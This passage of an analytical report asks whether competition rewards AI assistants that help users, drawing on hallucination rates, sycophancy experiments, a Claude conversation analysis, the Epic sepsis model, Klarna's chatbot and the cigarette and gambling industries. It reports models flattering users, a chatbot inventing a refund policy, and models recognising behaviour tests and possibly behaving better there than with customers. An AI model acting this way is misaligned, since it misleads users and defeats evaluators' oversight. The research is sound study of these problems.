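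The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions and measures how often a model that doesn't answer correctly gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know. Leading models differed widely in late 2026. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*, published in November, gives a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, published in October, gives 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 ran at their maximum effort settings.

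These figures leave out the questions a model gets right. Suppose two models each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly. If one guesses on 59% of the rest, it will give about 24 wrong answers. If the other guesses on 4%, it will give one or two. But a model that answers 95 correctly and guesses on 59% of the rest will give only about three. A buyer therefore needs to know both how many questions a model answers correctly and how often it guesses on the rest, preferably for the kind of question the buyer will ask.

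Even so, this sort of information could reveal a hidden fault to customers before they buy. It is much less clear whether they use it, and nobody seems to have published evidence that customers leave models with high guessing rates. GPT-6.2 Astra came second on Artificial Analysis's general index of ability in the same month that the firm reported the model's 59% guessing rate, so a buyer who looked only at the ranking would not have learned about the guessing. Fradkin's comparison of Claude and Gemini also showed that published scores alone don't decide what people buy.

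Tests are also better at ranking models than at showing whether any of them is good enough. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research group that also runs a well-known index of AI capabilities. None of them, including the two at the top of that index, met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. METR asked software maintainers to judge code that recent AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding test. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the code that passed the test's automatic checks, so a buyer relying on the pass rate would have expected about twice as much usable work as the agents delivered.

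Faults of character are harder to test for than faults of competence. In another METR note, from November 2026, researchers had AI agents explore 19 tests of how well models behave and 36 tests of what they can do. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because something in the behaviour test looked fake. A model that recognises a behaviour test may behave better in it than it does with customers, as Christiano warned, but it can't pass a hard arithmetic test just by recognising it. Published scores are therefore likely to be most reliable for the faults that users could have found for themselves.

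None of these tests measures what happens to the person using the model. Even if GPT Base had answered every problem correctly and topped every ranking of mathematical ability, its users could still have done worse in their exams. Detecting such an effect takes a trial in which some people work without AI. METR expects these trials to become more expensive as AI improves, because the tasks people do with AI will take longer and longer to do by hand.

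## Whether users prefer the systems that serve them better

A user who can tell which of two assistants helps more may still choose the other because it is nicer to use. In the formula V = qB + A, the trials with programmers and pupils concerned q, the share of the benefit that users can see. The other unknown is how users respond to appeal, A, when it conflicts with benefit, B. Sycophancy is the best-studied example of this conflict, partly because researchers can increase or reduce a model's flattery by changing a sentence or two of its instructions.

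### How often models take the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared 11 language models with human advisers. On 3,027 requests for personal advice, the humans endorsed what the person had done or planned to do 39% of the time, and the models' average was 48 percentage points higher. In a separate set of statements about harmful or dishonest actions, the models endorsed the action 47% of the time. One statement came from someone considering pasting a former supervisor's signature onto some work and submitting it.

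These percentages cover only the answers that clearly endorsed or rejected an action. For the advice requests, the typical model gave about 885 such answers, so most of its replies took no clear side.

Cheng and colleagues also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers judge who was at fault. The readers had blamed the poster every time, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the same study, explains that each model had to reply with only a verdict of guilty or not guilty. The result is weaker evidence of flattery than it looks, because random verdicts would have favored the poster 50% of the time. Separating flattery from poor judgment would also require knowing how often the models blamed posters whom the readers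 had cleared.

### What approval does to a quarrel

To see how flattery affects people, Cheng and colleagues asked 800 people in the United States to recall a real conflict, such as one about leaving somebody out, and discuss it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. A random half talked to a version instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other half to a version instructed to treat them as the opposite. In another experiment, 804 people imagined being the poster in one of the Reddit quarrels and read a single approving or disapproving reply.

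| Approving version compared with disapproving version | Imagined quarrel | Real quarrel |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to make amends | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Rating of the answer's quality | 9% higher | 9% higher |
| Trust in the model's competence | 6% higher | 8% higher |
| Trust in the model's morals | 6% higher | 9% higher |
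| Willingness to use the model again | 13% higher | 13% higher |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the quarrel. Of those who had read a disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one.

The approval swayed people even when they knew it came from a machine. In a third experiment, with 801 people, participants who believed a human had written the reply trusted it more than those who thought it came from an AI, but it had no more effect on their view of the quarrel. Participants often described the approving model as "objective" or "fair". Someone who mistakes flattery for an impartial opinion will count it as help, so a rival that advertises impartial advice would be offering them something they think they already have.

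Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem. But their experiments compared a model that approved of everything with one that disapproved of everything, and a frank friend would do neither. They acknowledge that they had no neutral version, explaining that people often took "neutral" replies as approval. People could be expected to prefer approval to condemnation, particularly when the quarrels were real, since some of them had presumably behaved well. The experiments also asked people after one conversation whether they intended to return, but did not record who did.

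### Liking one chatbot and learning from another

In the Korean article *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (roughly, "It Is People Who Choose the AI That Agrees with Them"), Lee (2026) describes an experiment that Hall and Hart published in *Computers in Human Behavior*. Each of 438 participants picked a relationship problem they cared about and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One affirmed the participant's views, another challenged them, and the third was a popular model with no special instructions, which Cheng and colleagues had not included.

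People who talked to the affirming chatbot liked it more, enjoyed the conversation more and were more eager to use it again. People who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more. They also wrote longer replies and explained their thinking more fully. The ordinary chatbot had much the same effects as the affirming one.

The Turkish pupils who practised with GPT Base didn't realise that they were learning less. Hall and Hart's participants did report a difference in learning, but the challenging chatbot still wasn't the favourite. This result is harder to reconcile with the claim that competition rewards helpfulness than the Turkish one, because better information about benefit would not obviously have changed it. However, each participant used only one chatbot, so nobody knowingly gave up learning for comfort. People may also write more when contradicted simply because they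 are defending themselves, and people's sense of having learned something is a poor measure of learning.

Users also like assistants to agree with them on subjects other than relationship problems. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) gave 1,000 people assistants with different personalities and opinions. Participants consistently preferred the assistants that shared their opinions and found them more trustworthy.

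### Flattering advice compared with no advice

None of this shows whether people would have decided better without a chatbot, which Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. In March 2026 they gave 1,510 people ten decisions each from a set of 30. The decisions included estimating a tax bill, dividing money between a savings account and the stock market, and choosing how much of $3 to send to a stranger. For each decision, participants first said which way they were leaning. They then made some of the decisions, chosen at random, without a chatbot. Before making the others, they talked for about three minutes with either an ordinary chatbot or one instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning.

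The ordinary chatbot did flatter people. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning. One would expect this to push people further in the direction they already favoured. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% predicted that AI advice would widen the gap between those inclined to send the stranger a lot and those inclined to send little.

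Talking to the ordinary chatbot brought people with opposite leanings closer together. Without a chatbot, they ended up about 1.03 standard deviations apart, where a standard deviation measures how widely people's choices vary. After a conversation with the chatbot, the gap was 0.22 smaller, or about a fifth. The estimated gap shrank in 25 of the 30 tasks, with no sign that moral or subjective decisions were an exception. With the more flattering chatbot, 77% of the considerations supported the participant's leaning, and the gap was about the same as with no chatbot. So flattery weakened the advice, but even this much flattery did not make it worse than having no chatbot by this measure.

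People can move closer together without making better decisions. In the tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations, a modest improvement. Most of the tasks had no correct answer. In those, the evidence of benefit is that participants felt more confident they had chosen well, but flattery could also produce that confidence.

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people learn from the advice while discounting the flattery they expect. Suppose an honest adviser would give the café owner's business plan 5 out of 10, and AI assistants usually add 2. An owner who knows this hears 7, subtracts 2 and reaches the right answer. If a new model adds 4, the same owner hears 9, still subtracts 2 and ends up at 7, which is too optimistic. An inexperienced owner who hears 7 from an ordinary assistant and subtracts nothing makes the same error. In line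 with this, people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their original leaning than people who used it less, though the two groups may differ in other ways.

This correction works only if better plans still get higher marks. If an assistant gives every plan a 10, even a very experienced owner can't tell from the marks which plans are better.

### Whether users want more flattery than they get

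Conlon and Schwardmann also tested whether customers would reward a more flattering product. After each conversation, participants rated the chatbot and said whether they wanted the same one or a different one for a later task. The researchers acted on these answers for a random 1% of participants, so the answers had consequences.

The more flattering chatbot did slightly worse on every measure. On a five-point scale, participants rated it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. About 65% of all answers favoured keeping the same chatbot, and the rate was 1.5 percentage points lower for the more flattering version. That difference could be due to chance. Participants chose to keep the newer GPT-5.2 about 5.6 percentage points more often than the older GPT-4o, nearly four times the difference between the more and less flattering versions.

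If competition rewarded ever more flattery, models should have become more flattering over time. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies, including GPT-5.6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and found no upward trend in flattery since 2024. None of these models was as flattering as the more flattering chatbot in their experiment, although any of the companies could have matched it by adding a sentence to a model's instructions.

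This is good evidence against a race towards extreme flattery, but it doesn't favour the optimists either, since flattery has not declined. All 102 models gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. A customer who wanted to avoid the habit by changing supplier would therefore have found it everywhere, to varying degrees. It looks like the kind of shared bias that cannot cancel out in Collina and colleagues' model of competition. (The comparison used each model's first reply to a fairly dry question about a decision, so it could miss flattery that builds up over a long or emotional conversation.)

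Participants in the experiment turned down extra flattery, but the experiment did not test whether they would have liked a franker, less flattering chatbot than those on the market.

### A preferred level of flattery

These results are consistent with each other if people like flattery only up to a point. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be close to the amount people like most, which economists call a bliss point. Users would then be happier with a chatbot that agrees with them than with one that disapproves or challenges them, as Cheng and colleagues and Hall and Hart found. Adding flattery to an ordinary chatbot would make them slightly less happy, as Conlon and Schwardmann found. The public backlash in 2025 against an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users excessively also fits this explanation.

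A small extension of the formula shows what this implies for competition. Let f be the amount of flattery. Suppose that each unit takes 2 off the benefit, and that appeal rises at first and then falls as the praise becomes cloying:

B = 10 − 2f and A = 6f − f².

Perceived value is then V = q(10 − 2f) + 6f − f². As flattery f increases, appeal rises at the rate 6 − 2f and visible benefit falls at the rate 2q. Perceived value is highest where these rates are equal, at f = 3 − q.

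| Share of benefit the user can see (q) | Preferred flattery (f) | Benefit at that level (B) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 0 | 3 | 4 |

A user who can see half the benefit values an assistant with no flattery at 5, one with the preferred amount (f = 2.5) at 11.25, and one with f = 4 at 9. The worst flatterer would therefore be at a competitive disadvantage, but the frank assistant would be at a greater one. Both would be under pressure to move to f = 2.5, where the user gets half the benefit the frank assistant would provide. The numbers are invented, but the general point doesn't depend on them. If users object to too much flattery, competition will limit it, but that limit may not be close to the amount that serves users best.

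Nobody has measured how the same people respond to the full range of praise on the same topic, so a preferred level is a plausible interpretation of several experiments, not a finding of any one. Averages can also hide large differences between users. If some want much more praise than others, an assistant that adapts to each person could give those who want the most far more than the average user would tolerate.

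The topics differ as well. Someone estimating a tax bill mostly wants the right figure and has little pride at stake if the chatbot corrects their estimate. Someone discussing a quarrel with a sister may want support as much as advice. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that flattery may do more harm where people's identities are involved, and suggest politics and personal conflict as likely examples.

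Research on political topics gives some support to this. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* covers three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four models. PsyPost's *sycophantic chatbots inflate peoples perceptions that they are better than average* reports that conversations with the sycophantic versions made people's attitudes more extreme. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, however, ordinary models had no such effect in these experiments. The effect therefore depends on which version people talk to, even on a heated topic. Researchers can instruct a model to flatter people in harmful ways, but this doesn't show that the product on sale does the same harm.

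A developer might hope to avoid the trade-off by making a chatbot that is frank but pleasant. Tech and Social Cohesion's *Designed to Agree* describes two experiments in which a chatbot challenged the political views of 1,035 American adults. One version paraphrased what people said, asked them questions and acknowledged their side of the argument. People who talked to it became less extreme in their views and less hostile to those who disagreed. If customers like such a chatbot as much as a flattering one, a firm could offer it without losing them.

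It may be hard to train a chatbot to sound warmer without also making it less reliable, though. Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026), in *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes and tell people what they want*, report that chatbots trained to sound warmer became up to 30% less accurate and 40% more likely to endorse users' false beliefs. Training meant to change the chatbots' tone also changed what they told people, which is an unwanted form of generalisation.

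### What users rate highly in real conversations

Experiments last a few minutes, and their participants are paid. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined ordinary use instead. It used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, so that nobody had to read users' messages. The models looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would lead the user to form false beliefs, make value judgments that were not really their own, or act against their values.

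Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a service with 100 million daily conversations would have about 76,000 such cases a day. Including moderate cases, the rate was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle and below 1% in software development. False beliefs usually came from flattery rather than invention by the model. Users put forward a suspicion or a grand idea about themselves, the model confirmed it, and they built on the confirmation.

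To see what users liked, Sharma and colleagues examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential had a higher share of thumbs up than average. This held for all three kinds of risk and was consistent across subjects.

When the conversation contained signs that the harm had happened, ratings depended on the type of harm. They were well below average when users had come to regret their actions or value judgments. Some of these users had sent a partner or relative a message that the AI wrote, then came back to complain that "it wasn't me". The email writer whose assistant drafts everything could end up in this group. Ratings stayed above average when users had adopted false beliefs. Most of these users showed no sign of doubting those beliefs, so they had nothing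 to complain about.

Customers may well punish harm once they notice it, but the ratings are weak evidence for this, because the classifier often identified harmful actions and judgments by the user's expressions of regret. A conversation in which the user says "you made me do stupid things" was unlikely to get a thumbs up. People who regretted an action but never returned to say so would not appear in the group at all.

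Sharma and colleagues state several other limits. Users rated whole conversations, so a thumbs up may have been for something other than the risky part. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a franker reply. People who leave ratings may not resemble those who don't, the data come from one company's assistant, and the classifiers make mistakes. The analysis also covers only single conversations, so it cannot show whether a user who was pleased at the time was badly harmed months later.

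In the rated conversations, disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. This is consistent with the flat trend Conlon and Schwardmann found, because they sent every model the same messages, whereas real users may have started to confide more or ask for more personal advice. Sharma and colleagues could not identify the cause, and the mix of people leaving ratings may also have changed.

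### Whether training passes the preference on

Training directly on thumbs up and thumbs down would reward the conversations that put users at risk. Developers normally use a preference model instead, which is a second model that grades answers during training. Sharma and colleagues tested whether such a model would reproduce users' preferences.

They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited a disempowering answer, for example by asking the assistant to make a moral decision for the user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 32 answers to each. The researchers then used a preference model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to select the highest-scoring answer from a growing number of these. The more answers there are to choose from, the more strongly the selected answer reflects the model's scoring. The share of disempowering answers among those selected would therefore rise if the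 model tended to score them above other answers, and fall if it scored them below.

The share of disempowering answers hardly changed. The standard preference model did not strongly favour these answers or reliably penalise them. For comparison, the researchers also used a grader that avoided them whenever possible.

This is better than the raw ratings would suggest, and it shows that a developer's grader doesn't have to reward everything its customers like. But if a model has learned from other parts of its training to make people's decisions for them, selecting its answers with a neutral grader would not remove the tendency, and users' ratings would not alert the developer to it. The prompts were artificial and chosen to provoke bad answers, so the result may not hold for ordinary requests. It also concerns one company's preference model, and a firm under more pressure to increase use could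 train a grader that follows users' ratings more closely.

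## What happens when the buyer is not the person affected

Hospitals choose the software that monitors emergency patients for signs of infection, and shops choose the chatbot that answers a customer's complaint about a missing refund. Competition therefore favors systems that benefit the buyer, and harm to patients or customers matters only if it also hurts the buyer. Even if the people affected notice every fault, the buyer could still renew the contract.

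### Harm that costs the buyer little

Suppose AI saves the buyer an amount s on each case, but leaves the affected person worse off by h than the old service did. Let r be the share of that harm that comes back to the buyer, for instance because customers leave or sue. The buyer comes out ahead if

s > rh, or r < s/h.

The online essay *Where will call center workers go* puts the cost of a human agent at $2 to $10 a call and predicts that AI agents will cost pennies. Suppose a bank saves $5 a call by switching to AI, but the switch costs callers an average of $12 in wasted time and unsolved problems. The bank and its callers are together $7 a call worse off, but the bank still gains unless the callers' loss ends up costing it more than $5 a call, about 42% of what the callers lose.

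That share can be small because customers can't leave the chatbot without leaving the bank. Someone who calls four times a year loses $48. If moving to another bank would cost $150 in time and worse loan terms, that customer will stay, and the bank saves $20 a year. Because the bank sells its services as a package, which is called bundling, it can keep the worst part without losing the customer. A pupil whose school has bought poor tutoring software would have to change schools to avoid it, and an unconscious patient can't leave at all.

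Organisations have the records to judge a system better than any one user can, but they don't always use them.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. About one in three patients who die in hospital has it, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, and prompt treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which supplied software to 56% of American hospitals and health systems, released a model in 2018 to warn staff about sepsis. The model was a statistical formula, far simpler than a language model. Every 15 minutes, it calculated a risk score from a patient's records, and it sent an alert if the score was above a threshold the hospital had chosen. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that 170 of Epic's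 customers were using it in hundreds of hospitals by 2021.

In June of that year, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published what they described as the first independent test. They examined about 38,500 stays at the university's hospitals from December 2018 to October 2019 and checked how well the model's scores predicted which patients developed sepsis. They left out alerts that came after a clinician had intervened.

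Out of every 1,000 stays, about 66 involved sepsis. The model raised an alert in 181 stays, 22 with sepsis and 159 without, and missed the other 44 sepsis cases, two-thirds of the total. Only about five of the 181 alerts were for patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, and those were the alerts that could have helped most.

A standard measure of a sepsis model is how often it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing would give 50%. Epic reported 76% to 83%, but the Michigan team found 63%.

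Singh traced the gap to the way Epic defined sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing records, which vary between hospitals, and treated sepsis as starting when a clinician acted on it. The formula also used antibiotics as a warning sign. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders antibiotics, and the score rises at 12:15. The score is right, but the doctor learns nothing from it. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later evaluation covering 77,000 patients, in which the model looked accurate if the researchers counted predictions it made after tests and treatments for sepsis. A hospital that only checked whether high scores matched diagnoses could therefore have been satisfied with the model.

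Epic replied that Michigan had chosen a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to check many patients, and had ignored the tuning that should come before use. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed more cases, and the 63% figure doesn't depend on the threshold. Epic's point about tuning is stronger, because some hospitals reported benefits after refining the model, although this took at least a year.

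### Why hospitals adopted it

Epic included the model at no charge in software that the hospitals already depended on. A rival's alarm would have had to justify a separate purchase and the work of connecting it to Epic's records. Singh credited Epic with letting developers run their own models in its system, but also called it a "walled-garden app store", according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Wachter, in *Damn it, they're good*, describes a similar contest today between AI start-ups and the companies that sell record systems, and considers what happens when the built-in tools are merely "good enough".

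Epic also paid some health systems up to $1 million for adopting its predictive algorithms, according to an investigation by the news site STAT described in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds*. Epic responded that its voluntary rewards programme required a sepsis model, but not necessarily Epic's. Even by Epic's account, hospitals qualified by having a model, regardless of whether it detected sepsis.

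Hospitals did have a reason to want an alarm that worked, because federal agencies judge them on sepsis. Singh concluded that this one would not improve their results. The hospitals were therefore failing to check a free product more than they were trading patients' health for savings. Epic told customers the model was highly accurate, and Michigan's own health system had licensed it before anyone had tested it independently. Patients could do little to correct the mistake, because if an alert fails to go off and treatment starts six hours late, the family will probably never learn that the hospital had an alarm.

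### What Epic and the hospitals did next

Complaints from staff had an effect within weeks. According to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, about a month after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses reported getting too many. STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn't predict victory* reports that elsewhere, doctors learned to ignore the alerts or hospitals switched them off. But the nurses complained about the false alarms, which they could see. Pausing the alerts gave them relief but did not help the patients whose sepsis the model had missed.

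A better model took longer. Epic began work on one in February 2021 and released it in August 2022, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. The work began four months before the Michigan study was published, so its publication can't have prompted the work, though complaints from hospitals may have. The new model uses an international definition of sepsis, and each hospital can adjust the model to its own past patients.

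*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems that had all made this adjustment. For the figures on alerts, the study set the threshold at each health system so that the model caught 60% of cases.

| New version of the model | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
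|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often a patient with sepsis scored higher than one without | 82% | 85% | 90% | 92% |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts for each case that began within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

The new version did better than the original at every site. Only 7% to 14% of the patients flagged by the original had sepsis. Most of the new version's alerts are still false alarms, though, and the study did not test whether using it reduces deaths.

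Hospitals were slow to adopt the new version. In August 2025, three years after its release, 95 organisations were using it and more than 100 still used the original. Michigan, whose researchers had exposed the problem, went back to the original for its alerts and kept it until late 2024.

Meanwhile, the evidence against the original model had grown. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) tested it in two county emergency departments and was one of several outside studies to find that it performed poorly. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies with a total of 922,754 patients and found a score of 65% on a measure for which Epic had reported 76% to 83%. Results varied enormously between hospitals. Vaidya reports that Epic responded that the review mostly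 covered its first-generation models. That is a fair defence of Epic's current product, but the findings still matter for patients at organisations that use the old one.

Epic did replace a poor product with a better one, and the original may also have helped in some places. Epic (2021) cited an independent study in which its warning system led to faster antibiotics and better outcomes. It is harder to show that competition produced the improvement. Wong and colleagues note that better results have been reported for several other sepsis models than for Epic's new one, which is nonetheless in use at 731 hospitals. Epic's new model does outperform most of the other tools that hospitals commonly use. More rivals are arriving, including one from the start-up Bayesian Health cleared by the Food and Drug Administration, so hospitals may soon have more reason to compare.

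Staff have begun to object to more than false alarms. Over the past two years, nurses in California and New York City have demonstrated against untested algorithms in hospitals, according to Scientific American. They have more leverage than patients because a hospital can't run without nurses.

### Automated customer service

The sepsis model often failed both hospitals and patients, but customer-service software can do what its buyer wants and still leave some customers worse off.

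Sometimes the buyer and the person affected both gain. An adviser at the cosmetics company L'Oréal used to click through about 15 screens over 10 minutes to issue a discount code, and can now type a request instead. AI tools have cut handling time per case by 64%, according to PYMNTS's *L'Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026). The company saves on wages and the customer gets the code sooner. Their interests diverge when a company uses AI instead of an adviser for problems that the AI can't solve.

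*Where will call center workers go* reports that companies have not yet replaced human agents on a large scale, mainly because the technology isn't good enough. A few prominent firms dismissed their call-centre workers and rehired them soon afterwards. Rogelberg reports in *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* that American companies have kept hiring overseas. AI may even be making this easier. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune (2026) that labour is easier to trade between countries when language is less of a barrier.

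Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, is a well-known example of a firm that changed its mind. In February 2024 it announced that a chatbot built with OpenAI was handling two-thirds of its customer-service chats and doing the work of 700 full-time staff (Fortune, 2024). It expected to gain $40 million from the chatbot. Fifteen months later its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, admitted that too much attention to cost had led to "lower quality", and promised that customers would always be able to reach a human.

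Klarna's reversal was smaller than it sounded. The new scheme had two agents at that point, according to Ivanova (2025) in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reports that Siemiatkowski hoped the scheme would eventually replace "the few thousand human agents" Klarna used through outside contractors. The recruits were therefore meant to replace other people, not the chatbot. Klarna said the scheme was "not a step back from automation", according to Mousico in *Klarna Reverses AI Customer Service Overhaul*.

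Klarna kept expanding its use of AI. Siemiatkowski told investors that by November 2025 the chatbot was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million (Customer Experience Dive, 2025). Klarna's quarterly spending on customer service and operations had risen from $42 million to $50 million in a year, but its active users had increased by 32%, so the cost per user fell by about 10%. Klarna (2026) reported 49% fewer staff company-wide than in late 2022 and 104% more revenue. *Klarna Strategy Playbook 2026* (2026), a report by the consultancy WhiteSight, puts the chatbot's share of service chats at 80%. In November 2026 Klarna gave a small group of users an AI assistant that also handles returns and bookings, according to EconoTimes' *Klarna Opens Its AI Shopping Assistant to a Small Group*.

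### How customers rate the chatbot

Klarna says customers are as satisfied with its chatbot as with its human agents. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, said customers complained of generic answers and found the chatbot couldn't handle complicated questions. Both could be right, because most questions are easy. Suppose 80% of questions are easy and 20% are hard, and satisfaction out of 100 is as follows.

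| | Simple enquiries | Hard enquiries | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human agents | 85 | 75 | 83 |
| Chatbot | 90 | 55 | 83 |

The averages in these invented figures are equal, even though customers with hard problems are much less happy with the chatbot. Real comparisons can also be skewed if the chatbot passes its hardest cases to human agents, because those cases will lower the humans' ratings. Klarna also reported 25% fewer repeat issues, which could mean that the first answer solved more problems or that more people gave up.

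A limited chatbot does less harm if customers can get past it. The technology writer Gergely Orosz tested Klarna's and found it "underwhelming" because it recited the company's documents. But it did not make anything up, and it quickly passed the conversation to a human. So the promise of a human agent may have mattered more to customers with hard problems than one would guess from the small number of recruits.

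There is little sign that customers forced this promise by leaving. Leggett warned that people who get poor service eventually get fed up and leave, but Klarna's user numbers were rising rapidly. Shoppers choose Klarna to spread out a payment, not for its chatbot, and someone who still owes three instalments can't cancel the debt by leaving. Klarna may still have made the promise because it feared losing customers, since Siemiatkowski said the promise mattered for the brand.

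### When the buyer pays for mistakes

A company can take years to drop an AI system even when its failures are obvious. Ivanova reports that McDonald's tried AI ordering at its drive-throughs for three years before giving up. During the trial, the system tried to add bacon to an ice cream and gave one customer an order for 260 Chicken McNuggets. Customers could see such mistakes at once, and the company had to deal with the food and the queue.

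Executives may persist with AI because they are watching their rivals. In an IBM survey of 2,000 chief executives, 64% said the risk of falling behind led them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understood the value. Only a quarter of AI projects had delivered the promised return, and 16% had spread across the whole company. This suggests companies hold back many projects that disappoint them. But a chatbot that saves a company money by wearing callers out could earn an excellent return.

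Legal liability can make the buyer pay even if no customer leaves. Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, and the airline had to give the customer $880 after arguing unsuccessfully that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot did. If the airline saved $5 a call, 176 calls would cover that. The case probably matters more as a warning to other companies, which now have a reason to check what their chatbots promise. Liability is less help to a caller who hangs up after 20 minutes of generic answers, because the caller was promised nothing false and has no sum of money to claim.

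## How harmful and demoralising products stay on the market

Cigarettes have sold well for more than a century, even though they harm the same people who choose and pay for them. Several mechanisms can keep a product on the market while it leaves its users worse off, and some of them apply more fully to AI assistants than others.

### Addiction and delayed harm

*Mortality in relation to smoking* (Doll, Peto and colleagues, 2004), a 50-year study of male British doctors, found that those who kept smoking died about ten years younger than those who never smoked. Most of this harm comes decades after the first cigarette, so a 20-year-old smoker learns little about it from experience. By the time the damage shows, nicotine has made it hard to stop. In a 2015 survey by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 68% of adult smokers wanted to quit and 55% had tried in the past year, but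 only about 7% had recently succeeded.

Cigarette sales were slow to fall after smoking was linked to lung cancer. Studies in Britain and the United States reported the link in 1950, when Americans smoked about 3,500 cigarettes per adult a year. By 1963 they smoked more than 4,300. The long decline began after the Surgeon General, the government's chief spokesman on public health, published a report on smoking in January 1964. About 42% of American adults smoked in 1965 and about 11% in 2023. Between those years, governments banned cigarette advertising on television and radio, raised taxes and restricted smoking indoors. In 1998 the manufacturers also agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years. The effects of these measures are hard to separate, but price clearly matters. In rich countries, a 10% price rise typically cuts consumption by about 4%.

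Cigarette manufacturers competed on health by adding filters in the 1950s and later selling "light" cigarettes, which gave low tar readings on a testing machine. But people drew harder on them than the machine did, or covered the ventilation holes with their fingers. The new designs seemed safer to worried customers, yet in 2001 the National Cancer Institute found no convincing evidence that they had improved public health. Electronic cigarettes, which do help some smokers quit, reached the United States more than 50 years after the studies that linked smoking to cancer.

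The harm from an AI assistant can be delayed, as it is with cigarettes, although giving up an assistant causes nothing like nicotine withdrawal. Someone who lets an assistant draft every awkward email feels no loss on the first day. By the time they notice that they can't face writing one themselves, giving up the assistant has become harder.

### Profit from a minority of heavy users

Most people who play gambling machines lose a little money and come to no harm, but the machines' owners get a large share of their revenue from problem gamblers. The Australian Productivity Commission's *Gambling* (2010) estimated that about 4% of adults played the machines at least once a week, and that about 15% of these regular players were problem gamblers. Problem gamblers accounted for roughly 40% of all the money spent on the machines, though estimates ranged from 22% to 60%.

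Suppose a club takes $1 million a year from its gambling machines, $400,000 of it from problem gamblers. Safer machines that halved problem gamblers' losses and changed nothing for anyone else would cost the club $200,000 a year. A casual player who dislikes the machines and stays away might cost it $50. Because customers affect revenue according to how much they spend, a product can disappoint most of the people who try it and still do well in a competitive market.

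Norway removed its gambling machines in July 2007, and the state gambling company later introduced new ones with compulsory limits on losses. Lund (2009) surveyed players before and after the removal and found that they gambled less and had fewer problems afterwards. If most of them had moved to other forms of gambling, the removal would have done little good.

Whether an AI assistant shares this mechanism depends on how its developer makes money. Heavy users are the least profitable under a flat monthly fee, but advertising and in-app purchases can make them the most profitable. A developer that switches from one to the other therefore changes which users it most wants to keep, even if the model stays the same.

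### Weak self-control

People can also use a product more than they want to without being addicted in the way smokers are. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) measured this with about 2,000 American smartphone users. They offered some participants about $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use of social media and similar apps over three weeks. They gave others a tool for setting limits on their own future use.

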